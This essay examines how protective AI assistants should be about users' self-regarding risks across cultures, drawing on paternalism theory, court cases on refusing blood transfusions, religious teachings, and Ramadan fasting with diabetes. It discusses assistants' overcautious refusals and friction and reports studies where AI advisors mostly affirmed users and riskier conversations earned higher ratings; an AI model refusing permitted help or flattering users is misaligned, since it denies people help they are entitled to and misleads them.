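# Should AI Assistants Be Equally Protective About Personal Risk in Every Culture?

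## What it means for an AI assistant to be paternalistic

Many people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to think through decisions about their own lives, and some of those decisions are dangerous. A person may want to fast while ill, jump from a cliff with a parachute, or turn down a treatment that doctors recommend. The assistant can help, help with a warning, or decline, and each response reflects a judgement about how far to protect people from themselves.

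Societies differ on when to protect adults from risks they choose to take. Some laws allow a risky choice that others forbid, and some religions honour practices that a doctor would discourage. A handful of assistants serve users in most of the world, so their developers have to decide how much localization to allow, meaning how far an assistant's behaviour should change with the user's country, language or culture.

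### Paternalism and self-regarding choices

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for a paternalistic act. The act interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. Lying to someone meets the first condition, and so does withholding information they have a right to. A warning label on a cigarette packet does not, because the smoker remains as free as before.

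Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, and Richard Thaler, an economist, use "paternalism" more loosely. They include "nudges", which are changes in how a choice is presented that make people more likely to do what serves their own ends while leaving every option open. Enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out is one example. Dworkin replies that "benevolence" would describe nudges just as well. But the looser usage makes sense for assistants, since they influence people almost entirely through what they present and how they present it. Paternalism in an assistant is therefore best understood as interfering with or steering a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. Under this definition, an assistant is not being paternalistic when it tries to talk a user out of something at the user's request, because the user has consented.

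It is less clear that refusals can be paternalistic, because nobody has an obvious right to a chatbot's help. Daniel Groll (2018) describes a closely parallel case in *Paternalism and Rights*. Fatima is losing her hearing from going to loud concerts, but she ignores her doctors' warnings. She can get to tonight's concert only in her friend Rob's car, so Rob hides his keys to protect her hearing. Many people would call this paternalistic, even though the car and keys are his. Groll argues that this is because competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely, or overridingly, for their own good. Others may help them, but only if they care whether the help is welcome.

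On that account, a refusal is paternalistic when the developer designed it for the user's own sake. If the developer fears a lawsuit, or thinks the same instructions would help a poisoner, the refusal has a different basis, though its wording may be identical. Developers usually have several motives, so many refusals will be only partly paternalistic.

The choices at issue are self-regarding, meaning that their main foreseeable risks fall on the person who makes them. The word "main" is needed because hardly any risk falls on one person alone. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill acknowledged this objection to his own view in *On Liberty* (1859), writing that "No person is an entirely isolated being" and that self-inflicted harm reaches families and dependants. He argued that a choice stops being a private matter when it breaks a definite duty to particular people or creates a definite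 risk of damage to others. For example, he thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, but that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk. In his view, society could bear the vaguer losses for the sake of freedom.

That answer depends on what people owe their relatives. Where families believe they should have a say in an adult son's safety, some of what Mill regarded as a vague loss will look like a broken duty. Groll notes the worry that acts concerning only the person who acts are "vanishingly small" in number, and avoids the problem by asking why the other party is stepping in.

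### Soft and hard paternalism

In *On Liberty*, Mill considers a man starting across an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill argues, a bystander may seize him and turn him back, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But if the bridge might hold, Mill thinks only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing justifies the risk. Others should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think clearly.

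Soft paternalism means stepping in only to check that a choice is informed, voluntary and competent. Hard paternalism means overriding or obstructing the choice even when it meets all three conditions. Both kinds of paternalist will hold a man back from an unsafe bridge until he knows about the danger, but the hard paternalist may continue to hold him back after he knows.

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that we may seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. An AI assistant nearly always has time to give a warning, so this kind of emergency rarely arises. But the assistant has little way of telling whether the user is a child, drunk or in despair.

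In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a chapter that reprints his 1971 essay on legal paternalism, Joel Feinberg turned Mill's exceptions into a test of voluntariness. A person takes a risk fully voluntarily when they know the relevant facts and act without pressure or compulsion. Misinformation, excitement, alcohol, neurotic compulsion and immature reasoning all make a choice less voluntary to some degree. Under this test, the state may stop people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or temporarily to find out whether it is. If a man is about to chop off his own hand, anyone may restrain him, since people in their right minds hardly ever do that. A tribunal should then ask only whether the choice is really his, not whether it is wise.

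Feinberg tests this on a patient, Mr Roe, who asks Dr Doe for a harmful drug. In one version, Roe denies that the drug is harmful. He is wrong about a medical fact, so he would not be doing what he means to do by taking it, and the state may back the doctor. In another, Roe says that he wants to be harmed. That is so unusual that others may presume some impairment until the evidence shows otherwise. Feinberg has the most trouble with a third version, in which Roe accepts the danger because he expects the pleasure to be worth it. If the drug brought an hour of mild euphoria and then an agonising death, Feinberg would again presume that the choice was not voluntary. If it did its damage over decades, as tobacco does, he would let Roe have it. The state could keep confronting users with the medical facts, with "no softening of the gory details", but it could not forbid them to take the drug.

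One reason not to forbid a risk that seems unreasonable is that whether it is reasonable depends partly on the person's values. Feinberg lists five relevant factors: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the person is to achieve their goal, how much the goal is worth to them, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. An expert can often estimate all of these except the worth of the goal, which is personal. A religious duty or a love of BASE jumping can affect that worth, so two people facing identical odds can reasonably decide differently.

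Richard Arneson (2005) explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that, for Feinberg, the harm people do to themselves by a sufficiently voluntary choice is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition, not even a reason that other considerations might outweigh. Russ Shafer-Landau admires Feinberg's case, but wrote in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) that it had once convinced him and that he had become less sure.

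The test is also hard to apply across cultures, because what seems strange varies from place to place. Feinberg's presumption rests on what "most calm and normal persons" would do, and the stranger the choice, the more evidence he wants that it is voluntary. A month of daytime fasting is ordinary in Cairo and unusual in rural Finland, so an observer who follows Feinberg's rule could question the same person much harder in Finland than in Cairo.

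### From a warning to a refusal

Protective behaviour is anything an assistant does to reduce a user's risk. Suppose someone wants a plan for swimming alone across a cold lake. From lightest to heaviest, the assistant could respond with:

1. a warning: it gives the plan and adds that cold water can disable even a strong swimmer;
2. a question: it asks how much cold-water experience the person has, and whether anyone will be watching;
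3. an alternative: it suggests swimming along the shore with a companion;
4. a referral: it points the person to a local open-water club or a doctor;
5. withheld detail: it discusses cold-water swimming in general but leaves out the plan;
6. a refusal: it declines to help with the swim at all.

The order is only approximate, because a referral takes nothing from the user when it accompanies a full answer but is a polite refusal when it replaces one. Timing also matters. An assistant that withholds the plan until the swimmer shows that they understand the danger acts like Mill's bystander, but withholding it after that is hard paternalism.

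Friction is harder to classify as paternalistic or not, as when an assistant leaves every option open but makes the user scroll past five caveats and confirm twice. Mill and Feinberg disagree about the nearest legal equivalent, which is discouraging a choice without banning it. Mill held that taxing drink solely to make it harder to get differs from prohibition only in degree and needs the same justification. Feinberg thought the state might be entitled to use taxes and regulation to make smoking less attractive, as long as it didn't ban it.

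Designers have paid less attention to the responses in the middle of the list than to those at its ends. According to *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to vulnerable users, existing methods treat safety and autonomy as a binary choice and leave the intermediate responses "largely unspecified".

### Influence without force

An assistant cannot fine people or lock them up as a state can, or control a prescription as a doctor does. The swimmer can close the window, ask a different assistant, or get into the lake. Overly restrictive responses may also defeat their own purpose, since *Adaptive Capitulation* notes that they invite people to disengage or find a way round them.

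An assistant's caution matters because many people trust its advice and report acting on it. In the UK survey behind the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, 67% of respondents said they trusted language models for information about health. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Although the researchers told everyone to treat the advice with caution, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said two to three weeks later that they had followed it. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% said so.

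Those numbers need some discounting because they are self-reports, and 59.5% of a control group that had only chatted about hobbies also reported following the chatbot's advice. An experiment with real money found much less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to an AI model, another person or nobody, then chose how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants rated the AI advisor as more rational and more trustworthy than the human one. Donations averaged £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 after none, but the differences were not statistically significant. People also seem to be selective about the advice they take. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral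 advice that an AI system had justified badly.

Giving to charity is very different from risking one's life, so neither result shows how far an assistant can sway someone set on a dangerous plan. The effect of a single conversation may well be small, but an overcautious setting in a popular model pushes everyone who asks in the same direction, while an overcautious doctor affects only that doctor's patients. Maier and colleagues make this point about generosity, arguing that even a small systematic bias could change behaviour across a population.

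Assistants can also lean towards too little protection. In the donation experiment, 87% of the AI advisors affirmed what the participant was inclined to do, compared with 47% of the human advisors, and no AI advisor challenged a participant outright. Users' ratings don't reliably reveal this problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for exchanges that risked distorting users' beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. Users gave the riskier exchanges higher approval ratings.

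No setting is neutral, then. Sunstein and Thaler point out that a cafeteria has to put its food somewhere, and any placement makes some choices more likely. An assistant that answers every dangerous question without comment also influences what users choose. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, is hopeful about AI tools that help people choose, because they could correct ignorance and bias while leaving the decision with the user, but he warns that such tools may be biased themselves or manipulate people. Mill wrote that anyone who overrules a person about their own affairs relies on general presumptions that may be wrong, and that outsiders are apt to misapply to the individual case. His warning applies well to assistants, which often have little more than a few typed lines to go on.

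### What could change from place to place

Localization could apply to four different parts of an assistant's behaviour, and arguments about it go wrong when people run them together.

Adapting factual information to the user's country is easy to justify. The emergency number is 999 in Britain and 911 in the United States, and laws and available treatments differ as well. An assistant that gives the wrong number has made a mistake, whatever one thinks about paternalism. Adapting tone is nearly as easy to justify. A blunt warning may work in one language and sound insulting in another, and few people would object to rewording it as long as it is still recognisably a warning.

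The threshold for protection is the level of risk at which an assistant goes from answering to warning, or from warning to refusing. A developer can set it with a flat rule. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a study of responses to people seeking advice online, instructed a model never to advise "skipping meals" or "other risky actions". That is a sensible precaution in an experiment on well-being, but read literally it would also cover every religious fast. Should the threshold be lower in a country where most people disapprove of the risk, and higher where they admire it?

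The remaining part is who the assistant treats as the decision-maker. It may treat the user's decision as the only one that counts, or suggest that the user should first consult a spouse, parents, a doctor or a cleric. This can vary even when the trigger is the same. For example, two assistants might step in at the same level of danger, but one might ask what the user wants while the other asks what the family thinks.

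Local facts can change how an assistant behaves even when these last two settings stay the same. If the nearest hospital is six hours away, the same accident is more likely to kill, so an assistant with a fixed trigger should warn sooner. The law where a user lives is also a local fact, and an assistant can report it. But if the assistant refuses to discuss something because it is illegal there, it gives the local legislature a say in the user's decision.

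The dispute is over what should trigger an assistant's protective behaviour and who should decide. On the one-standard view, the same risk should bring the same protective behaviour wherever the user is. On the local-standard view, the law and prevailing norms of the user's society should determine how protective the assistant is. On the user's-values view, the assistant should fit its protection to what the particular user says and shows they value, within limits that are the same for everyone. All three views allow the assistant to give local phone numbers and follow local manners.

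They differ in cases like these. An adult with insulin-treated diabetes, for whom fasting is medically risky, plans to fast for Ramadan and asks how to prepare. An experienced skydiver asks how to start BASE jumping, which means parachuting from fixed objects such as cliffs and bridges. An adult who intends to refuse a blood transfusion, even a life-saving one, asks for help putting the refusal in writing.

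## Refusing medical treatment: how law and religion differ

The last of those users, the adult who wants to refuse blood in writing, wants help with something many legal systems protect. Doctors in those systems need a patient's consent to treat them, and a competent adult may withhold it even when the treatment would save their life. Countries differ over what form a refusal must take, whether it still binds doctors once the patient is unconscious, and how much say other people have.

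### The competent adult's right to refuse

Bernice Brooks, a Jehovah's Witness, had made clear that she would not accept blood, but a lower court appointed a conservator to consent for her, and doctors gave her a transfusion. In 1965 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in her favour. Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) treats the case as an important statement of the American rule that adults may refuse treatment. It contrasts this with the rule for children, whom courts protect even when their parents object to a transfusion on religious grounds. In March 2026 India's Supreme Court restated an adult's right to refuse treatment, basing it on Article 21 of the constitution, according to the legal news site Verdictum (2026).

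The right to refuse treatment does not include a right to demand it. In 2020, a Frenchman wrote a directive asking doctors to keep him alive artificially even if he permanently lost consciousness. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Medmoune v France* (2026), a vehicle he had been repairing ran him over two years later, his brain went without oxygen for seven minutes, and his medical team decided unanimously to end life support. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 states, accepted that decision. Audrey Lebret, a professor of health law, told Courthouse News Service that the ruling was new because the court explicitly recognized that such directives are not absolute.

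Competence here means the ability to make a particular decision. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, and communicate a choice. Doctors must presume that an adult can do all four, and they may not infer incapacity merely from a choice they consider unwise. This rule is in tension with Feinberg's presumption that a very strange choice is probably not voluntary. An English doctor may well examine a surprising refusal more closely, but must find a fault in how the patient is deciding before concluding that the patient lacks capacity.

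A refusal also has to be informed. Someone who turns down an operation because they wrongly believe the tumour is harmless is in much the same position as Feinberg's Mr Roe, who wanted a drug because he was mistaken about its effects.

An advance directive lets people refuse treatment while they are competent, in case they later need it and can no longer decide for themselves. A valid directive is binding under English law, but one that refuses life-saving treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. Other countries give advance directives much less legal force.

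### Three patients who refused blood

Rosa Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness living in Soria in northern Spain, learned in 2017 that she needed surgery for a fibroid. She signed a directive before three witnesses refusing whole blood, red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma, and filed it in the regional register. When she began to bleed heavily in June 2018, she refused a transfusion again, this time on a hospital consent form, and agreed to go by ambulance to La Paz hospital in Madrid, which was known for treating patients without transfusions.

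While she was on the road, anaesthetists at La Paz faxed a duty judge. Their message left out her name and wrongly stated that she had verbally rejected "all types of treatment". An hour later the judge authorised whatever was needed to save her. Staff recorded that she was fully alert when she arrived, but nobody told her about the order or followed the usual consent procedure. She still expected a different, less invasive treatment. Surgeons removed her uterus and gave her three transfusions of red cells. She learned about the operation and the transfusions the next day.

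The Spanish courts rejected her complaint. According to Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the European court, they held that a refusal had to be in writing and incorrectly found that her consent form lacked a signature. They also held that her directive did not apply because she had reportedly been lucid enough to speak for herself, although nobody had asked her what she wanted.

In *Case of Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that Spain had violated the applicant's right to respect for private life, read in the light of her freedom of religion. The court began from the competent adult's right to refuse treatment, "notwithstanding the very serious, even fatal, consequences". It then set out, for the first time, how that right fits with the state's duty to protect life in an emergency. The patient must have refused freely, with legal capacity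 and an understanding of what refusal would mean, and the refusal must be clear, specific and current. If staff have reasonable grounds to doubt any of this, they must make reasonable efforts to resolve the doubt. If they still cannot tell what the patient wants, they should save the patient's life. This approach is a form of soft paternalism, as described earlier.

Spain lost because of how its officials reached the decision. The judge never learned that a written refusal existed, and nobody properly considered whether the patient could still decide for herself. The court did not question that the doctors had saved her life, and it did not say what should have happened if everyone had known the facts. It also left each state free to decide whether advance directives bind doctors.

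That freedom mattered seven weeks later, when the court decided *Case of Lindholm and the Estate after Leif Lindholm v. Denmark* (2024). Leif Lindholm, a 67-year-old Witness, fell through a roof in 2014, arrived at hospital disoriented and later lost consciousness. He was carrying a directive refusing blood transfusions, he had refused one during an earlier illness, and his family repeated his wishes to staff every day. Doctors tried other treatments until his haemoglobin had dropped to about a third of its earlier level, and then gave him blood. He died a month later from unrelated causes.

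The chief physician testified that he had never doubted what the family told him about Lindholm's wishes. But under Danish law a refusal of blood binds doctors only if the patient gives it during the current illness, after a health professional has explained the consequences. Lindholm could not have done that. One Danish court ruled for the family by two votes to one, the Danish Supreme Court unanimously reversed it, and the European court found no violation. The Danish legislature had worried that an unconscious patient might have changed their mind. That worry is reasonable for most people but weak for Lindholm, who had renewed his directive after facing the choice.

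In Japan's leading case, a woman with a liver tumour who had been a Jehovah's Witness for nearly thirty years went to a hospital in 1992 whose surgeon was well known for operating without blood. She and her husband signed a statement releasing the doctors from liability if she was harmed by not receiving a transfusion. The central issue was that the doctors did not tell her the hospital's policy, which was to avoid transfusing Witnesses as far as possible but to do it, with or without consent, if nothing else would save them. She lost more than two litres of blood during the operation, the doctors transfused her, and she lived for almost five more years.

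The trial court dismissed her claim because it considered an agreement not to transfuse void as contrary to public policy, according to *The first affirmative decision of patient's self-determination right in The Supreme Court*. A higher court reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the reversal in *Judgment ruling that the doctor has tort liability* (2000). It held that a patient's decision to refuse blood for religious reasons is part of her personal rights, and that the doctors should have explained the hospital's policy and let her decide whether to have the operation there. They were liable for the distress she suffered from being denied that choice. The judges did not say that the policy was unlawful, so a Japanese hospital that announced the same policy in advance would have been in a much stronger position.

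### Where other people have a larger part

Israel's *Patient's Rights Act* (1996) starts from informed consent, like the systems above, but adds an unusual exception. If a patient in grave danger refuses treatment they need soon, a clinician may treat them against their will if an ethics committee approves. The committee consists of a chair qualified to be a district judge, two specialist physicians, a psychologist or social worker, and a representative of the public or a religious authority. It must confirm that the patient has received the information needed for an informed choice, that the treatment is expected to significantly improve their condition, and that there are reasonable grounds to believe they will consent afterward.

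Since the patient must already be informed, the committee can override a choice that a soft paternalist would leave alone. The last condition limits that power considerably, however. A man who refuses an amputation out of terror may well be grateful a month later, but a committed Witness probably would not be, and a committee that applied the Act honestly would have to let her refuse. Members must predict what this particular patient will think, which is harder than deciding what most Israelis would think and leaves more room for wishful guessing.

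In China, relatives can sometimes make treatment decisions for a patient who is competent to make them. Article 1219 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires medical staff to explain serious treatment to the patient and obtain the patient's explicit consent. If explaining it to the patient is impossible or "inappropriate", they ask close relatives for consent instead. Doctors have a lot of latitude in judging what is inappropriate, and many Chinese families expect to hear a cancer diagnosis first and decide how much the patient should know.

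Chinese hospitals have sometimes insisted on the family's consent even in an emergency. In 2007, Li Liyun, who was heavily pregnant and critically ill, died in Beijing with her unborn child after her partner refused to sign for a caesarean and the hospital would not operate without his signature. Chinese law now lets the head of a hospital approve urgent treatment when staff cannot obtain the opinion of the patient or relatives. Practice also varies within China. Since 2023, the city of Shenzhen has required its hospitals to respect a valid living will about end-of-life treatment.

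Indian law involves families mainly after a patient loses capacity. On 11 March 2026 the Supreme Court allowed doctors to withdraw tube feeding from Harish Rana, who had been in a vegetative state since 2013. *The Right to Die with Dignity* (Mody, 2026) describes the ruling as the first full application of a framework the court laid down in 2018 and revised in 2023. Rana, who has since died, had left no living will, so his parents had to petition for him. The Delhi High Court had turned his father down in 2024. The Supreme Court acted after two medical boards and the parents agreed that he could not recover (JURIST, *India dispatch*, 2026).

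The court treated tube feeding as medical treatment, which doctors may stop, and asked whether continuing it was in Rana's best interests. According to Verfassungsblog's *Dignity at the End* (2026), the court also expanded the scope of the best-interests standard. A best-interests test can include what the patient would have wanted, but it protects those wishes less than a written refusal would, so Indian users have a practical reason to write one.

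South Korea's statute on life-sustaining treatment, as passed in 2016, ranks the evidence more explicitly. It covers patients who are close to death with no prospect of recovery. Doctors look first for the patient's documented decision. If there is none, they normally need two relatives to give matching accounts of what the patient wanted. If nobody knows what the patient wanted, the whole immediate family must agree. Relatives therefore serve as witnesses before they become decision-makers, a distinction that Chinese consent law does not make.

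### What religions require of a patient

The Witnesses base their refusal on a biblical command to "abstain from blood", which for decades they applied to whole blood and its four main components: red cells, white cells, plasma and platelets. In March 2026, the Governing Body, which sets doctrine, let members decide for themselves whether to have their own blood stored and returned to them, according to AABB's *Jehovah's Witnesses to Permit Autologous Blood Transfusion* (2026). In September, it also let them decide whether to accept the four components from another person. Jehovah's Witnesses' *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components* calls the decision "a matter of personal conscience" and leaves the refusal of whole blood unchanged.

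The surgeons gave Pindo Mulla red cells, which a Witness in her position today could accept within the rules or continue to refuse. AJWRB's *Jehovah's Witness Blood Policy 2026* (2026), from a group that campaigns to reform the policy, points out that two Witnesses with the same illness may now choose differently, and that many older directives record refusals their owners may no longer want. Two days after the September announcement, the group found pages for clinicians on the Witnesses' website that still described the old rule.

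In Jewish law, by contrast, the duty to preserve life, *pikuach nefesh*, overrides nearly every other commandment, so an observant Jew may be obliged to break the Sabbath to get treatment. Many authorities also hold that people do not own their bodies and may not simply decline to be healed. But *The Obligation to Heal and Patient Autonomy in Jewish Law* (2015) finds a tension between divine and human healing as far back as the Bible and the Talmud, and rabbis disagree about whether patients may be forced to accept treatment. Jacob Emden, in the eighteenth century, allowed people to force an established remedy on an unwilling patient. Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority of the twentieth century, worried that force could itself harm a frightened adult, and did not think the dying had to accept treatment that would only prolong their suffering.

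One such compromise, now Israeli law, follows a religious distinction between ending a life and letting it end. Under *The Dying Patient Law* (2005), doctors may not switch off a dying patient's ventilator, which runs continuously, but may decline to start the next round of a cyclical treatment such as dialysis.

Catholic teaching obliges people to use "ordinary" means of preserving life and lets them refuse "extraordinary" ones. Pius XII defined ordinary means in 1957 as those that impose no grave burden on oneself or others, which depends on the circumstances of "persons, places, times, and culture". The same course of chemotherapy could therefore be obligatory for one patient and optional for another who is frailer, poorer or further from a hospital. The Church does not consider it suicide to refuse treatment because it imposes a grave burden.

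The disagreement among Catholics is sharpest over tube feeding. John Paul II said in 2004 that giving food and water by artificial means is a natural way of preserving life, not a medical act, and is therefore obligatory in principle. Some Catholic theologians objected that a feeding tube can be as burdensome as any other treatment. Indian law would have allowed a Catholic family in the position of Harish Rana's parents to stop tube feeding, but under John Paul II's statement they would in principle have been obliged to continue it.

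Islamic jurists have mostly held that seeking treatment is permitted or recommended, and that a patient who declines it and trusts in God commits no sin. In a report they often cite, a woman with seizures asked the Prophet Muhammad to pray for her. He told her that he could pray for her healing, or she could be patient and be granted paradise, and she chose patience. Other jurists have held that treatment becomes obligatory when it is very likely to save a life. In 1992 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of scholars from many Muslim countries, judged treatment obligatory where neglect could cause death, the loss of an organ or disability, or where the disease is contagious. It did not require consent in a life-threatening emergency.

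A user's religion is therefore poor evidence of what they will want from a doctor. It might give them a reason to refuse treatment, a reason to accept treatment they dread, or a question they want to take to a particular rabbi, priest or mufti.

### Deciding with a family, or under its pressure

Philosophers who write about relational autonomy think the usual picture of consent, in which a patient weighs the facts alone, is too simple. People acquire their values from others and work out what they want by talking to them, so a decision reached with relatives, or even left to them, can be fully one's own. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought much of this work together in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). Ruiping Fan had gone further in a 1997 article, arguing that an East Asian principle of autonomy gives the final say to the family as a unit. The two positions differ when a patient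 disagrees with her family, because under Fan's principle her objection is not necessarily decisive.

Suppose a woman with cancer tells her doctor to discuss everything with her eldest son and do what he decides. She has agreed to this, so on Dworkin's definition nobody is treating her paternalistically. A doctor who insisted that she hear every statistic and choose alone would be overriding her wishes. Western law also allows patients to delegate decisions. Pindo Mulla's directive named a friend to speak for her, and Israel's Act lets patients appoint a representative. The decision remains the woman's because she knew what she was handing over and can take it back. If she later asks the doctor directly how long she has, her earlier instruction does not justify avoiding the question.

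The English case of *Re T* (1992) shows that the same words may not express the patient's own decision. T was 34 weeks pregnant and had been in a car accident. She was not a Witness, but her mother was, and after time alone with her mother she told staff that she did not want blood. The Court of Appeal held that doctors could lawfully transfuse her. Lord Donaldson reasoned that relatives may argue as hard as they like, but doctors should consider whether a patient means what she says or is saying it "for a quiet life". Persuasion is more likely to override a patient's will when she is tired, in pain and dependent on the person persuading her.

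The two women can be hard for an outsider to tell apart. Anita Ho warned in a 2008 article on family involvement in medical decisions against assuming that patients who give weight to their relatives' wishes are under undue pressure. A doctor has to ask about family to avoid failing the second woman, but will insult the first by treating every mention of family as a warning sign. The most useful question is what the patient thinks would happen if she said no.

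Religious communities raise the same difficulty. A critic of the Witnesses' policy told Religion News Service in March 2026 that members who defied the ban on donated blood "could be shunned", while the organisation's spokesman said in September that congregations do not involve themselves in decisions left to conscience. The prospect of losing friends is real pressure, but it cannot invalidate a refusal on its own, because then hardly any refusal by a member of a close community would count. It is a good reason to ask the patient in private, as AJWRB recommends.

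### What changes in an assistant's answer

Much of the practical advice for a user who wants help with a written refusal depends on the country. In Spain the assistant should explain how to register a directive and suggest carrying a copy, since registration alone did not help Pindo Mulla. In Denmark it should warn that doctors treating an unconscious patient are bound by a refusal given on admission, after a doctor has explained the risks, but not by a signed card. In Japan the user should ask the hospital in advance what it does when only blood would save a patient. In China it makes sense to talk to close relatives early, because staff may turn to them.

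An assistant must also be as careful with the religious facts. If its information about Jehovah's Witnesses predates September 2026, it is likely to draft a document refusing all blood components as a matter of doctrine. It should mention the change in doctrine once, ask which components the user accepts, and draft what they choose, including the refusal of all components that some will still want.

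Before drafting a refusal of treatment, the assistant can ask users of any nationality whether they understand that they might die, whether the document reflects what they want now, and whether anyone is pressing them to sign. These questions are close to the European court's conditions for a valid refusal, and they suit Israeli and Chinese users equally well. Israel's Act does not support an assistant that declines to help, because it gives the power to override a patient to a five-member committee that must examine that patient's case. A chatbot that declined to help every Israeli user would be using that power without examining each case.

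Family-centred customs affect whom the assistant suggests involving. If a user says that her brother will decide about her treatment, the assistant can help her write down what he should know. If she says he will throw her out unless she agrees, it should help her find a way to speak to the doctor alone. If a son asks how to keep a diagnosis from his mother, the assistant could suggest first finding out how much she wants to hear, since some patients in every country want to hear very little.

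An assistant that intends to hold something back should tell the user so, because people who know about a restriction can go elsewhere, as the Japanese court reasoned. If the user is bleeding heavily, the assistant should first advise them, whatever their culture, to call an ambulance and tell the crew that they refuse blood. A person who refuses blood may still want other treatment, as Pindo Mulla did.

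## Fasting for religious, political and personal reasons

A refusal of food is harder to interpret than a refusal of blood, because people stop eating for many reasons. Mwananchi's *Shakahola suspects resume fasting to protest alleged mistreatment* reports on three women who stopped eating while awaiting trial in a Kenyan prison. Their lawyer told the court that one was on a prayer fast and the other two were protesting against ill-treatment by guards. The magistrate ordered the prison to take them to hospital.

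People usually classify a fast by its setting and purpose. Skipping breakfast and lunch is devotion during Ramadan and dieting before a wedding, but it may be a symptom of anorexia nervosa in someone who is terrified of eating again. The classification has legal consequences. An English judge held in 1995 that a prison should respect a competent prisoner's refusal of food, yet English law lets doctors tube-feed a patient detained with anorexia without her consent. An assistant that considers only how long someone has gone without food will misjudge many of these people.

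### Ramadan and diabetes

During Ramadan, healthy adult Muslims take no food, drink or oral medicine from dawn to sunset for 29 or 30 days. The Quran excuses people who are ill. They can make up the days later or, if they will never be well enough, feed the poor instead. Many people with diabetes qualify for this exemption. The International Diabetes Federation, in *14th DaR Conference presents updated Ramadan Guidelines and Risk Calculator* (2025), estimated that more than 150 million Muslims have diabetes.

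In a healthy person, insulin falls between meals and the liver releases stored sugar to supply the brain. Someone who injects insulin, or takes a sulfonylurea tablet that makes the pancreas release it, may still have a lot of insulin in their blood while fasting. Their blood sugar can then fall too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause confusion, a seizure or unconsciousness. Cutting the dose too far raises blood sugar, and a very large meal at sunset can do the same. In type 1 diabetes, where the body makes little or no insulin, a shortage can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A day without water adds the risk of dehydration, especially for people who work outdoors in the heat.

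The best-known evidence on how many people fast anyway is EPIDIAR, a retrospective survey of 12,243 people with diabetes in 13 countries, published in 2004. *Implementation of Ramadan-specific diabetes management recommendations* reports that 43% of those with type 1 diabetes and 79% of those with type 2 had fasted. Severe hypoglycaemia became 7.5 times as common among people with type 2, according to *Telemonitoring in fasting individuals with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus during Ramadan*. The rate started low, rising from about 0.4 to 3 cases per 100 people a month.

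EPIDIAR relied on participants' memories, and treatment has improved since. The Arab Diabetes Forum's recommendations, *Fasting safely during Ramadan with diabetes*, suggest that education before Ramadan, adjusted doses, better glucose monitoring and newer drugs may have reduced the extra risk. *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 (GLP-1) during Ramadan* reports that one systematic review found less hypoglycaemia during Ramadan than before it, particularly among people on newer drugs. But about half of the 68 papers in *Impact of Ramadan Diurnal Intermittent Fasting on Hypoglycemic Events* were randomised trials, and people in trials tend to get closer supervision than ordinary patients.

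Fasting is still considerably dangerous for the sickest patients. At a Pakistani hospital, doctors advised 130 high-risk patients not to fast, but 52 fasted anyway. More than half of those 52 had hypoglycaemia, according to *Safety of high-risk diabetic patients during Ramadan at a tertiary care hospital*. In CREED, a study of patients in several countries during Ramadan 2010, the rate of hypoglycaemia was 13.8% even in the group at very high risk. These rates differ too much to give any one patient a confident estimate of the risk.

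*Options for Controlling Type 2 Diabetes during Ramadan* notes that people who fast against advice often feel well enough to manage. In *Association between the 2026 IDF-DAR risk category and Ramadan fasting intention*, Polat, Tunç Karaman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 adults with diabetes at a Turkish clinic during Ramadan 2026, before telling them how risky fasting would be for them. About 21% of the high-risk patients intended to fast for the rest of the month, compared with 39% of the low-risk patients and 47% of those in between. Habit seems to matter too, since people who had fasted the year before had about 25 times the odds of intending to fast again, although that estimate is very imprecise. The survey covered only one clinic and recorded people's intentions, not whether they fasted.

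### A risk score that doctors and clerics share

*The 2026 Update of the IDF-DAR Risk Calculator*, by Afandi, Suliman and colleagues, describes a score for sorting these patients by risk, published by the International Diabetes Federation and the Diabetes and Ramadan International Alliance. A clinician adds up points for 14 factors, including the type of diabetes, treatment, past hypoglycaemia, kidney and eye damage, frailty, physical work and the length of the fast. Pregnancy, advanced frailty and dementia each add 6.5 points, enough alone to put a patient in the top category. Wearing a continuous glucose monitor subtracts half a point, and having had no education about fasting adds one.

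| Score | Medical opinion | Religious guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0 to 3) | Fasting is generally safe, with a medical check, monitoring and perhaps a change in medication | Fasting is obligatory unless it causes physical hardship or the person needs food, drink or medicine |
| Moderate (3.25 to 6) | Safety is uncertain, and the patient needs strict monitoring | Fasting is preferable, but health concerns raised with a doctor can excuse the patient |
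| High (above 6) | Fasting is unsafe, and doctors should strongly advise against it | The exemption for illness applies |

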